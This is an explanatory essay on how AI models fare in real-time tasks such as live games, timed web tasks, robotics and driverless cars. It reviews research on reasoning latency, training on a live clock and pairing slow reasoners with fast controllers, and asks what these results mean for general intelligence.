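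Tang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra review the live attempts and assign a main cause to each of 2,326 failures. It attributed 19% to thinking for too long. Another 21% were unfinished attempts with no more specific cause, some due to slow servers. In 13%, the model acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted. In a driving game, for instance, Astra identified a gap in the road ahead and free pavement to its right, but waited for a second and crashed. In another 9%, the model missed a change on the screen.

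By this count, slowness explains at most about 40% of the failures. Comparing results with the clock paused and running gives a higher figure for the stronger models, since pausing removed about two-thirds of Claude's failures at high effort. The first count includes weak models that would have failed anyway. Delay can also cause errors that look like something else. If a button moves while a model is thinking, a reviewer may record the missed click as poor mouse control.

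### When more thinking stops helping

On the paused clock, all six models did better at high reasoning effort than at low effort. On the token clock, Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% at low effort to 30% at high effort and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 54% to 34%, while Kimi-K3 rose from 24% to 36%. Tang and colleagues describe the live results as mixed too.

The pattern is clearer in the averages over all three live runs, where more thinking rarely helped. Of the nine models tested at both effort settings, six scored about 3 to 7 points lower at high effort, and the other three scored less than 1.5 points higher.

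The same thing happens outside games. *Gaia2* (2026) tests AI assistants on everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, some of which they must complete at particular times. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on ordinary tasks the longer it thought, but worse on timed ones:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Ordinary tasks | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

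When the researchers removed the delay caused by writing, the high setting's score on the timed tasks rose from 0.0% to 34.4%. The model could work out what to do in about a third of these tasks, but with the delay it always finished too late.

A single effort setting is a crude way to control thinking, because the time available can change within a task. In *Tetris*, an example from Tang and colleagues, a player can compare several places for a piece while it is high above the stack, but as it falls, the player has to choose one in time to move the piece there. A model that always thinks for the same length of time will either compare too few places early on or still be thinking when it needs to move the piece.

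### Slowing the game down

Aggarwal and Welleck also ran their 100 games at speeds between live and paused. Running a game at a sixteenth of its normal speed gives a model roughly the same advantage as making the model 16 times faster. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra passed:

| Speed of the game | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 1/4 | 17% |
| 1/16 | 48% |
| 1/64 | 57% |
| Paused | 75% |

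Among the running games, the largest jump in performance came when the speed dropped from a quarter to a sixteenth of normal. At a sixteenth, a ten-second decision takes up about 0.6 seconds of game time, roughly as long as the adults in Der and Deary's study took to choose between four buttons. Astra began to do well when its delays, measured in game time, became similar to a person's.

At 1/64 speed, the same decision takes less than 0.2 seconds of game time, which is faster than people can make such choices. Astra still scored 18 points lower than when the games paused. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult as long as anything is moving. The model may also have done better in paused games because it got more information. Each observation in a paused game had three to six frames, which show how things are moving, while a running game returned a single screenshot. Time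 alone may therefore account for slightly less than the full gap between 9% and 75%.

Extra reasoning also became more useful as the games slowed down. Raising reasoning effort from low to high added one point at normal speed, 15 points at 1/64 speed and 17 points when the games paused.

The 9% doesn't measure Astra's success rate on live tasks in general, because the researchers chose and rebuilt the games so that players would have to react to what they had just seen. They rejected versions in which a player could stop the moving parts or work out the whole solution in advance, both of which are often possible in everyday life.

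Speed was not the main problem for every model. A second version of each game kept the same goal and controls but did not require quick reactions. Astra passed 66% of these. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, passed 2% of them and 1% of the live games, so a faster chip would have helped it little.

### People on the same clock

Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online to try the same live tasks, with five attempts at each.

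| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 72.0% | 31.7% |
| Web tasks | 7.3% | 52.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Over all 50 tasks, people passed about 33% and Astra about 43%. This ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Astra's pass rate in the games works out to about 28%, so people would have had the higher overall pass rate if slightly more than half of the tasks had been games.

These results make it hard to treat failure under time pressure as a sign that a system lacks general intelligence. If Astra isn't generally intelligent because it fails most live games, then people who fail 93% of timed web tasks would seem not to be either. The web tasks can't easily be dismissed as demanding more than a normal human pace, because they imitate things people do, such as booking cinema seats and bidding in auctions, and the designers tried to keep them feasible for people.

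A better answer is that people would improve with practice. Someone who used the same booking page every day might pass most of the tasks these participants failed, and general intelligence is partly the ability to learn from practice. This is a good reason not to conclude much from a first attempt, but it applies to models too, because a model that fails a live game may also lack practice at acting in time.

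A model that passes a task on the paused clock and fails it on the live clock can work out what to do, but not at that speed. The failure is little evidence that it reasons badly, but it still counts against the model if general intelligence means success at a range of tasks that includes live ones. Pausing can remove the point of a task. For example, someone who could return a serve only if the ball stopped in mid-air could not play table tennis.

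The comparison with people was also uneven in several ways, some of which favoured people and some the models:

- **One frame per second.** The models received one screenshot per second, while people saw continuous movement. An enemy in a game could turn around between two screenshots. People also acted more often, about every 0.87 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for the models.
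- **Marked screen elements.** The models received a list of the things they could click on, with labels. The researchers did this so that trouble finding a button wouldn't hide a model's ability to act in time. It probably helped more on web pages, which consist largely of buttons and text boxes, than in games.
- **Free typing.** The clock did not count the time a model's clicks and keystrokes took to carry out. A model could fill in a text box instantly, whereas people used up their time typing.
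- **Unfamiliar rules.** The web tasks had detailed rules that people had not met before. Participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked, but saw the page itself only when the clock started. Many had probably played games like *Snake* before.

The web tasks seem to have rewarded throughput, because reading and typing quickly gave a player a large advantage. The games depended more on latency. The results fit the earlier distinction between the two, with models showing higher throughput and people showing lower latency.

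In the other, smaller human comparison, Aggarwal and Welleck report that one of them tried 20 of their live games without having seen them before and passed nine, or 45%, in an average of 2.2 minutes. Astra took 7.2 minutes per game and passed 9% of the full set. One player and 20 games are too few to estimate a typical person's pass rate reliably, but that rate would have to be far below 45% to match Astra's.

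### Training a model on a live clock

Most language models learn to reason on problems with no time limit, so little in their training teaches them when to stop. Schneider and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, could learn this in two simple games. In *Frogger*, a frog has to cross a road without being hit, and in *Snake*, a snake has to collect food without running into anything. The model received the games as text, so the experiment tested speed but not vision.

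The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. They measured time in tokens, and at the fastest setting the game updated after every 50. They made three changes to the usual method:

1. The model practised in games that kept running while it reasoned.
2. It received each new state of the game immediately, even in the middle of its reasoning, so that it could change its mind.
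3. It started with plenty of time, and the time between updates then shrank in stages.

The third change started at 1,600 tokens between updates and shortened the interval every 40 steps of a 640-step training run. To reach a target of 50 tokens, each stage multiplied the interval by

(50 ÷ 1,600)^(40 ÷ 640) ≈ 0.81,

so the model had about a fifth less time at each stage than at the one before.

The researchers added the changes one at a time to find out what each contributed, and tested the resulting models on *Snake*. The table shows the average reward, where 1 is a perfect score. The unseen task, left out of training, was to eat numbered pieces of food in the right order.

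| Training | Practised tasks, 200 tokens | Practised tasks, 50 tokens | Unseen task, 200 tokens | Unseen task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| + games that keep running | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| + gradually less time | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

At 64 tokens per second, 50 tokens take less than a second. The model that had practised only in games that waited earned a reward of 0.02 at this speed. Practising in games that kept running raised its reward to 0.55, and all three changes together raised it to 0.85. The model size and clock speed stayed the same, so the improvement came from training. On the unseen task at the fastest speed, the second and third changes together added only 0.08.

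### Acting quickly without reasoning

Schneider and colleagues also trained a reactive agent, which chose each action immediately, without writing any reasoning. It was never late, but its average reward fell by 28% between the practised tasks and the unseen ones, while the largest drop among the reasoning agents was 10%. Reasoning therefore seems to help an agent handle new tasks even when time is short. Without it, an agent can carry over a habit that no longer works, such as a snake that has learned to head for the nearest food and loses when the order matters. This is a modest test of generality, though, because each game had only one unseen task, with the same controls as the practised ones.

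The next table shows how the agents failed on the unseen *Frogger* task, in which the frog had to cross the road and come back. The second agent had a fixed limit on its reasoning, so it always chose an action before the next update.

| Training | Tokens between updates | Failed by not acting in time | Failed by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
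| Games that wait | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| All three changes | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| All three changes | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The first agent is a clear case of reasoning well but acting too late. With 400 tokens between updates, it won about half of its games, and none of its losses were caused by a wrong move. Its lack of wrong moves at 50 tokens is less informative, since a car usually hit the frog before the agent could make one. The second agent always acted on time, but with only 50 tokens to think, it usually made a fatal mistake. The agent trained with all three changes still made both kinds of error, but it won far more often than the others at the faster speed because it could decide how long to think.

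### Is slowness a limit of reasoning?

A model can be slow because its hardware is slow, because it has not learned to think briefly, or because the problem can't be solved in fewer steps, and only the third would be a limit of reasoning itself.

Tang and colleagues estimated the effect of faster hardware by changing the number of tokens a model could write per simulated second. These are the pass rates at low reasoning effort:

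| Model | 32 tokens per second | 64 | 128 | No time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |

At 128 tokens per second, all three models came within six points of their score when reasoning took no time. A modest increase in writing speed would therefore remove most of the penalty for brief reasoning on these tasks, as long as the network and screenshot processing added no delays. Aggarwal and Welleck's games are more demanding, and Astra would need to be about 16 times faster to pass half of them.

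The experiment by Schneider and colleagues shows that training can matter just as much, at least for a small model in simple games. It isn't yet clear whether the method would work for a model like Astra in a visual game. The method also requires control over the environment's speed, which is easy in a game but impossible on a real road. The researchers didn't test whether the model became worse at problems that reward long thought, such as mathematics. If it did, developers would have to choose between a model that responds quickly and one that is better at those problems.

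Some slowness will remain whatever the hardware and training. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, the argument takes at least as long as its steps added together. This limit applies to people too. Tennis players return serves using automatic processing built up through practice, because the ball would be past them before they could work out its path by deliberate reasoning.

The models tested so far don't appear to be close to this limit. The small model that scored 0.02 on *Snake* and the one that scored 0.85 had the same architecture and the same 50 tokens between updates, so the game didn't require the long reasoning that made the first model respond too late. The most informative experiment on the leading models would be to train one on a live clock, then retest it on live games and on the hardest mathematics it could do before.

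## Combining a slow reasoner with a fast controller

Engineers can pair a slow reasoner with a fast controller instead of training one model to both think deeply and react quickly. Human reflexes play a similar role. If you touch a hot stove, a spinal reflex pulls your hand away before you feel the pain, and nobody thinks you less intelligent because your reasoning played no part. But taking a taxi doesn't give a passenger the ability to drive. Whether the combined system counts as generally intelligent depends partly on whether the controller is more like the reflex or the taxi driver.

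### Reading unfinished reasoning

Wen and colleagues built such a pair from two DeepSeek language models after testing each kind of agent alone. They used three games: *Snake*; *Overcooked*, in which the agent cooks alongside a scripted partner; and *Freeway*, in which it crosses lanes of traffic. The reactive agent used V3, a model that answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step of the game. The planning agent used the reasoning model R1, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then carried out a plan of several moves. The games ran on a token clock. The scores below are averages over the three games, where 1 is the best result any agent reached.

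| Difficulty | Tokens per game step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, because it went for the nearest reward without considering what would follow. The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time for each step shrank, because its plans were for a situation that had already changed. Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker, which combines the two agents, fell only to 0.50 as the games got harder and to 0.58 as the time shrank.

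In AgileThinker, the planner works on a frozen copy of the game and writes out its reasoning without interruption. Towards the end of each game step, the reactive model receives the current game state and the planner's reasoning so far, even if it is unfinished. The reactive model's instructions describe this reasoning as a reference that may be out of date and allow it to choose a different move.

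In one game of *Snake*, an unfinished plan helped the reactive model avoid a crash. The planner was still processing a position from two steps earlier, but it had already worked out that eating the nearest apple would trap the snake. The reactive model used this partial result and headed for a safer apple. Without the planner, it went for the nearest apple and crashed three steps later. The partial result still helped after two steps because a warning about a trap stays useful for longer than an instruction to turn left immediately.

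Running two models at once also takes more computation, which could have explained the improvement. But when Wen and colleagues made the two take turns within the same total budget, the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work. The split needed some tuning, since out of 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive model did best with about 5,000 in *Freeway* and 2,000 in the other two games. The planner alone did slightly better than the pair when it had plenty of time, and the reactive agent alone did slightly better on easy games.

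AgileThinker kept its lead when the game ran on real time instead of a token count, but each step then lasted six minutes. At DeepSeek's speed of about 0.047 seconds per token, 2,000 tokens take about a minute and a half, so the "fast" half of the pair was fast only compared with the planner. The experiment is good evidence that slow reasoning can guide quicker decisions, but it doesn't show that this pair could keep up with a game at human speed.

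### Teaching a fast model between games

The slow model can also do its work before the game begins. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six kinds of game. (Tang and colleagues' Realtime-Bench is unrelated.) The models received each game as text, with a list of legal actions, so poor vision couldn't explain their failures. They scored up to 100 points for progress towards a target, such as passing 25 pipes in *Bird*.

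Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mario* | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| *Snake* | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| *Tetris* | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| *Temple* (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
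| *River* (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| *Bird* (timing flaps) | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six paused games and lost all six live ones. Its average score fell by 97%, from 43.9 in the paused games to 1.51 in the live ones, while Jev's roughly halved, to 13.51. But speed alone was far from enough, since all ten fast decision models in the study responded in under a second on average and their live scores ranged from 1.65 to only 16.62.

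Pan and colleagues then made GPT-6.1-sol Jev's teacher. Each round of teaching had four steps:

1. Jev played practice games live, while the system recorded what it observed, what it chose and how late each action took effect.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studied the failures. It returned to saved moments in the games, with the clock paused or slowed, and tried other moves.
3. It drafted written instructions, Jev tried them at its own speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revised them.
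4. The new instructions replaced the old ones only if Jev did better with them on a separate set of games.

In the final test, Jev played alone. Its instructions now included advice such as releasing the jump button before jumping again in *Mario*, and keeping an escape route in *Snake* instead of chasing food into a dead end. After two rounds, its average had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. This increase was about a third of the gap between its original live score and the 43.9 its teacher reached with the clock paused.

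Practice seems to have been essential. GPT-6.1-sol couldn't write useful advice about a fast game just by reading the records of Jev's failures. After one round of teaching based only on those records, Jev scored 13.08, slightly below where it started. It scored 14.14 when only the teacher practised, 13.07 when only Jev practised, and 19.35 when both did. The total amount of practice differed between these versions, so the comparison is rough.

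The instructions also helped other fast models that had not been involved in writing them. StartLux 4B's average rose from 12.22 to 25.05, although about four-fifths of that gain came from *Temple*. A larger version of StartLux improved overall but got worse at *Tetris* and *Temple*. Every test used the same six kinds of game that GPT-6.1-sol had practised on, so the results don't show whether the instructions would help in other kinds.

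### Robots that run at two speeds

A robot has a more basic need for a fast part, because it may drop what it is carrying or fall over if it stops adjusting its movements. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Figure, a humanoid-robot company, wrote in its 2025 account of its *Helix* control system that vision-language models are "general, but not fast", while earlier motor policies were "fast but not general". Helix combined a vision-language model, which interpreted the scene at 7 to 9 hertz (Hz), or updates per second, with a smaller network that controlled the upper body at 200 Hz.

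Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor that adds a bottom layer, which runs at 1,000 Hz and handles balance and contact. The slow layer sets goals, such as carrying the bowls to the counter, and the layers below it control every footstep. The robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, performing 61 actions in about four minutes without help. This is an impressive demonstration of one task, but it doesn't give a success rate or show how well the robot would perform in a different kitchen.

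The two rates can also be much closer together. *NebulaVLA* (2026) runs its planner at about 10 Hz and its controller at about 20 Hz. By contrast, *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the meaning of a scene changes only about once a second, while control needs 20 to 50 updates per second. In simulation, the system completed 94.5% of its tasks when its slow part updated every two seconds, compared with 95.2% when it updated every second.

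The fast controller has to be trained to use old information, however. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) also slowed their vision-language model to one update every two seconds, and success in simulation fell only from 85.2% to 81.8%. When they had trained the same design only on up-to-date information, the same slowdown cut success from 81.8% to 2.0%. That controller had learned to rely completely on the vision-language model's description of the scene, which was now two seconds old.

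Most of these tasks involve stationary objects, so slow updates are fairly harmless. Dey and colleagues therefore tested a simulated robot that had to grasp a rolling object after a bump changed its direction. Their two-speed system succeeded 44.7% of the time, compared with 12.7% for a conventional system that waited for its vision-language model on every cycle. When they moved a stationary object five centimetres as the robot reached for it, the two-speed system succeeded 51.5% of the time and the conventional one 9.5%. The fast part received its own camera images, so it could correct the movement before the slow part had detected any change.

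Separating the two parts also lets engineers enlarge the reasoner without slowing the robot. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) enlarged their vision-language model from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, which lengthened each pass through the model from 53 to 193 milliseconds. A robot that waited for the model slowed from 9.7 to 4.1 updates per second, whereas DASH stayed at 20.

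It is less clear how much this improved the robot's performance. In simulation, DASH beat the waiting version by between 1 and 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 250 attempts each. On a real humanoid, it succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts at picking up and placing objects, against 16 of 24. But the two versions also differed in how they joined one short sequence of movements to the next, and the researchers attribute the improvement to that difference. Removing the fast part's own vision network had a clearer effect, lowering success in simulation from 69.5% to 55.0%.

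Google DeepMind sells its reasoner and its controller as separate models. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planner that talks to people, breaks a job into steps and passes each step to whichever action model controls the robot. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* mentions that the same planner could direct a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot to fetch a snack. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the planner works out the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which removes the pauses typical of earlier systems. Hands were still a weak point in July 2026, when the humanoid could unscrew a light bulb in 92% of attempts but install one in only 36%.

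*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a better action model in November. Humanoids using it sorted metal brackets into trays on working production lines in Hungary and Germany with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). A reasoning model kept track of the workflow while the action model moved the arms and hands. The job was narrow, but the robots did it outside the laboratory and corrected some of their own mistakes.

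The fast controller may be skilful but unable to judge whether to act. When Yang and colleagues gave their robot an instruction that didn't match the objects in front of it, the robot still moved things around. They fixed this by having the slow model check the instruction against the scene and stop the robot if the two didn't match.

### Fast machines without general reasoning

Some machines perform very well at high speed without a general reasoner. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift responded in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots need about 220. But it could not recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could hit a gate at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked. Swift's vision also depended on the course looking much as it had in training.

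A table-tennis robot that David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind built in 2024 won 13 of 29 matches against people it hadn't met before. It beat every beginner and lost to every advanced player. One layer of the robot chose a type of stroke and another carried it out, but the robot was good only at table tennis, so a two-level design doesn't by itself make a fast machine general.

Driverless cars are a more interesting case because streets are so varied. Waymo compared its record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of comparable human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries. Safe driving is mostly noticing things and responding in time, and the cars do this better than most people.

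They often fail in a different way. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Faster braking would not have helped much, because the cars had trouble recognising what the closure and the patrol cars meant for them.

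Waymo's cars already use people at a remote centre as a slow reasoner in some unusual situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. The cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked the remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late, and some cars blocked the road while they waited. A slow reasoner that can advise one car well may not be able to advise a whole fleet in time.

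### Could a slow reasoner build its own fast skills?

Engineers supplied the fast part in all these systems. A more ambitious defence of the slow reasoner is that it could build the fast part for itself, much as people turn slow reasoning into quick habits through practice. The argument can be set out like this:

1. General intelligence is partly an ability to learn, so a task counts in a system's favour if the system can become competent at it through its own efforts, given reasonable time and tools.
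2. When a task needs quick responses, a slow reasoner can work out beforehand what to do and put the result into a fast form, such as instructions, a program or a trained network.
3. The fast form can then act without waiting for the reasoner.
4. So a general reasoner does not itself need to be fast.

Human engineers are the best evidence that slow reasoners can build systems with fast skills. No one on Kaufmann's team could react in 40 milliseconds, but they built a pilot that does. Machines have begun to do similar things. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to predict what the guards would do in its paused maze game, and GPT-6.1-sol's instructions made Jev a better live player.

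Wen and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea by asking R1 to write a program to play each game. In *Freeway* the program scored up to 0.96, because the game is small enough to search every possible route. The programs never scored above 0.24 in *Snake* or 0.59 in *Overcooked*. One of the *Overcooked* programs left the cook standing still with an onion whenever all the pots were full. R1 is an old model, and a current one would probably write better programs. But some skills are hard for any programmer to state as rules, so engineers usually train a network instead.

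A general model can also help with training. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains how Google's Gemini 4 Argon turns a camera recording of a real scene into thousands of simulated trials for a robot's action model to practise in. Gemini also helps researchers find out why a task failed. Google DeepMind says its new system learns tasks in weeks instead of months. People still decide what the robots should learn and run the process.

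The most doubtful premise is that building a skill amounts to having it. Kaufmann's team would lose to the champions if they flew the drones themselves, and we admire them as engineers rather than pilots. But we do credit a pianist with what her fingers do automatically. The difference seems to be that she carries the skill with her, chooses when to use it and can repair it when it goes wrong.

A slow reasoner that did the same with its fast part could reasonably be credited with the skills of both. This suggests a practical test of what counts as one system. Evaluators could fix the pair in advance and give it a wide range of paused and live tasks, without letting anyone swap in a new controller for each task. The pair could build new controllers, but evaluators would count the time and practice this took. GPT-6.1-sol and Jev come fairly close to such a pair, except that researchers designed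 the teaching process, the descriptions of the games and the lists of actions.

Even a pair that passed this test would have trouble with new tasks, because a skill that takes practice to build isn't there the first time a task comes up. People are also clumsy at first, so this alone is no objection, but they are seldom helpless. The person who tried Aggarwal and Welleck's live games passed nearly half of them at first sight, presumably by drawing on quick habits from other games and everyday life. A slow reasoner would need a similar stock of broadly useful fast skills, and the evidence on whether such skills carry over to new tasks is discouraging. Schneider and colleagues' reactive agent, for example, did much worse when the task changed.

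Emergencies are harder still, because there may be no second attempt. In January 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York, and the plane came down on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. Investigators later had pilots try to return to the airport in a simulator. Some succeeded when they turned back immediately, but the one attempt that allowed 35 seconds to assess the situation failed. A model that took 19 seconds per response could have responded about 11 times in the time the real crew had. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, could fly the plane largely by practised skill while he reasoned about where to land it.

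The best preparation for an unforeseen emergency may be a skill that gives the slow reasoner more time. If a car's fast controller can stop safely when it can't interpret a situation, the slow reasoner can work out what to do next under less time pressure. Stopping works well on a quiet street but is less useful in the middle of a busy junction, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight.

The need for practice also limits the argument. Pan and colleagues point out that their method requires games that a teacher can save and restart, which may not be possible in physical or irreversible situations. Swift learned to race in less than an hour of computing, but only because its designers had an accurate simulator and some data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Nobody has a comparable simulator for calming a violent patient. A slow reasoner could try to build one, but it would first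 need a lot of information about how such patients behave.

A reasoner would also need sensors. It can't deduce where a table tennis ball is now, however well it understands the game. The robot experiments suggest that passing the slow part's view of the scene to the fast part is a poor substitute for giving the fast part its own. Sminchisescu argues that there is no finished perceptual system to attach, because perception of the open world is unsolved and involves more than naming objects. A robot that recognises a door still has to find out whether it swings or slides and whether something is blocking it.

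The argument from self-built skills therefore supports only the claim that the reasoning part of a system can be slow if it has time to prepare and something to practise on. If a general intelligence must be able to learn live tasks, some part of the system still has to perceive and respond at the speed those tasks require.
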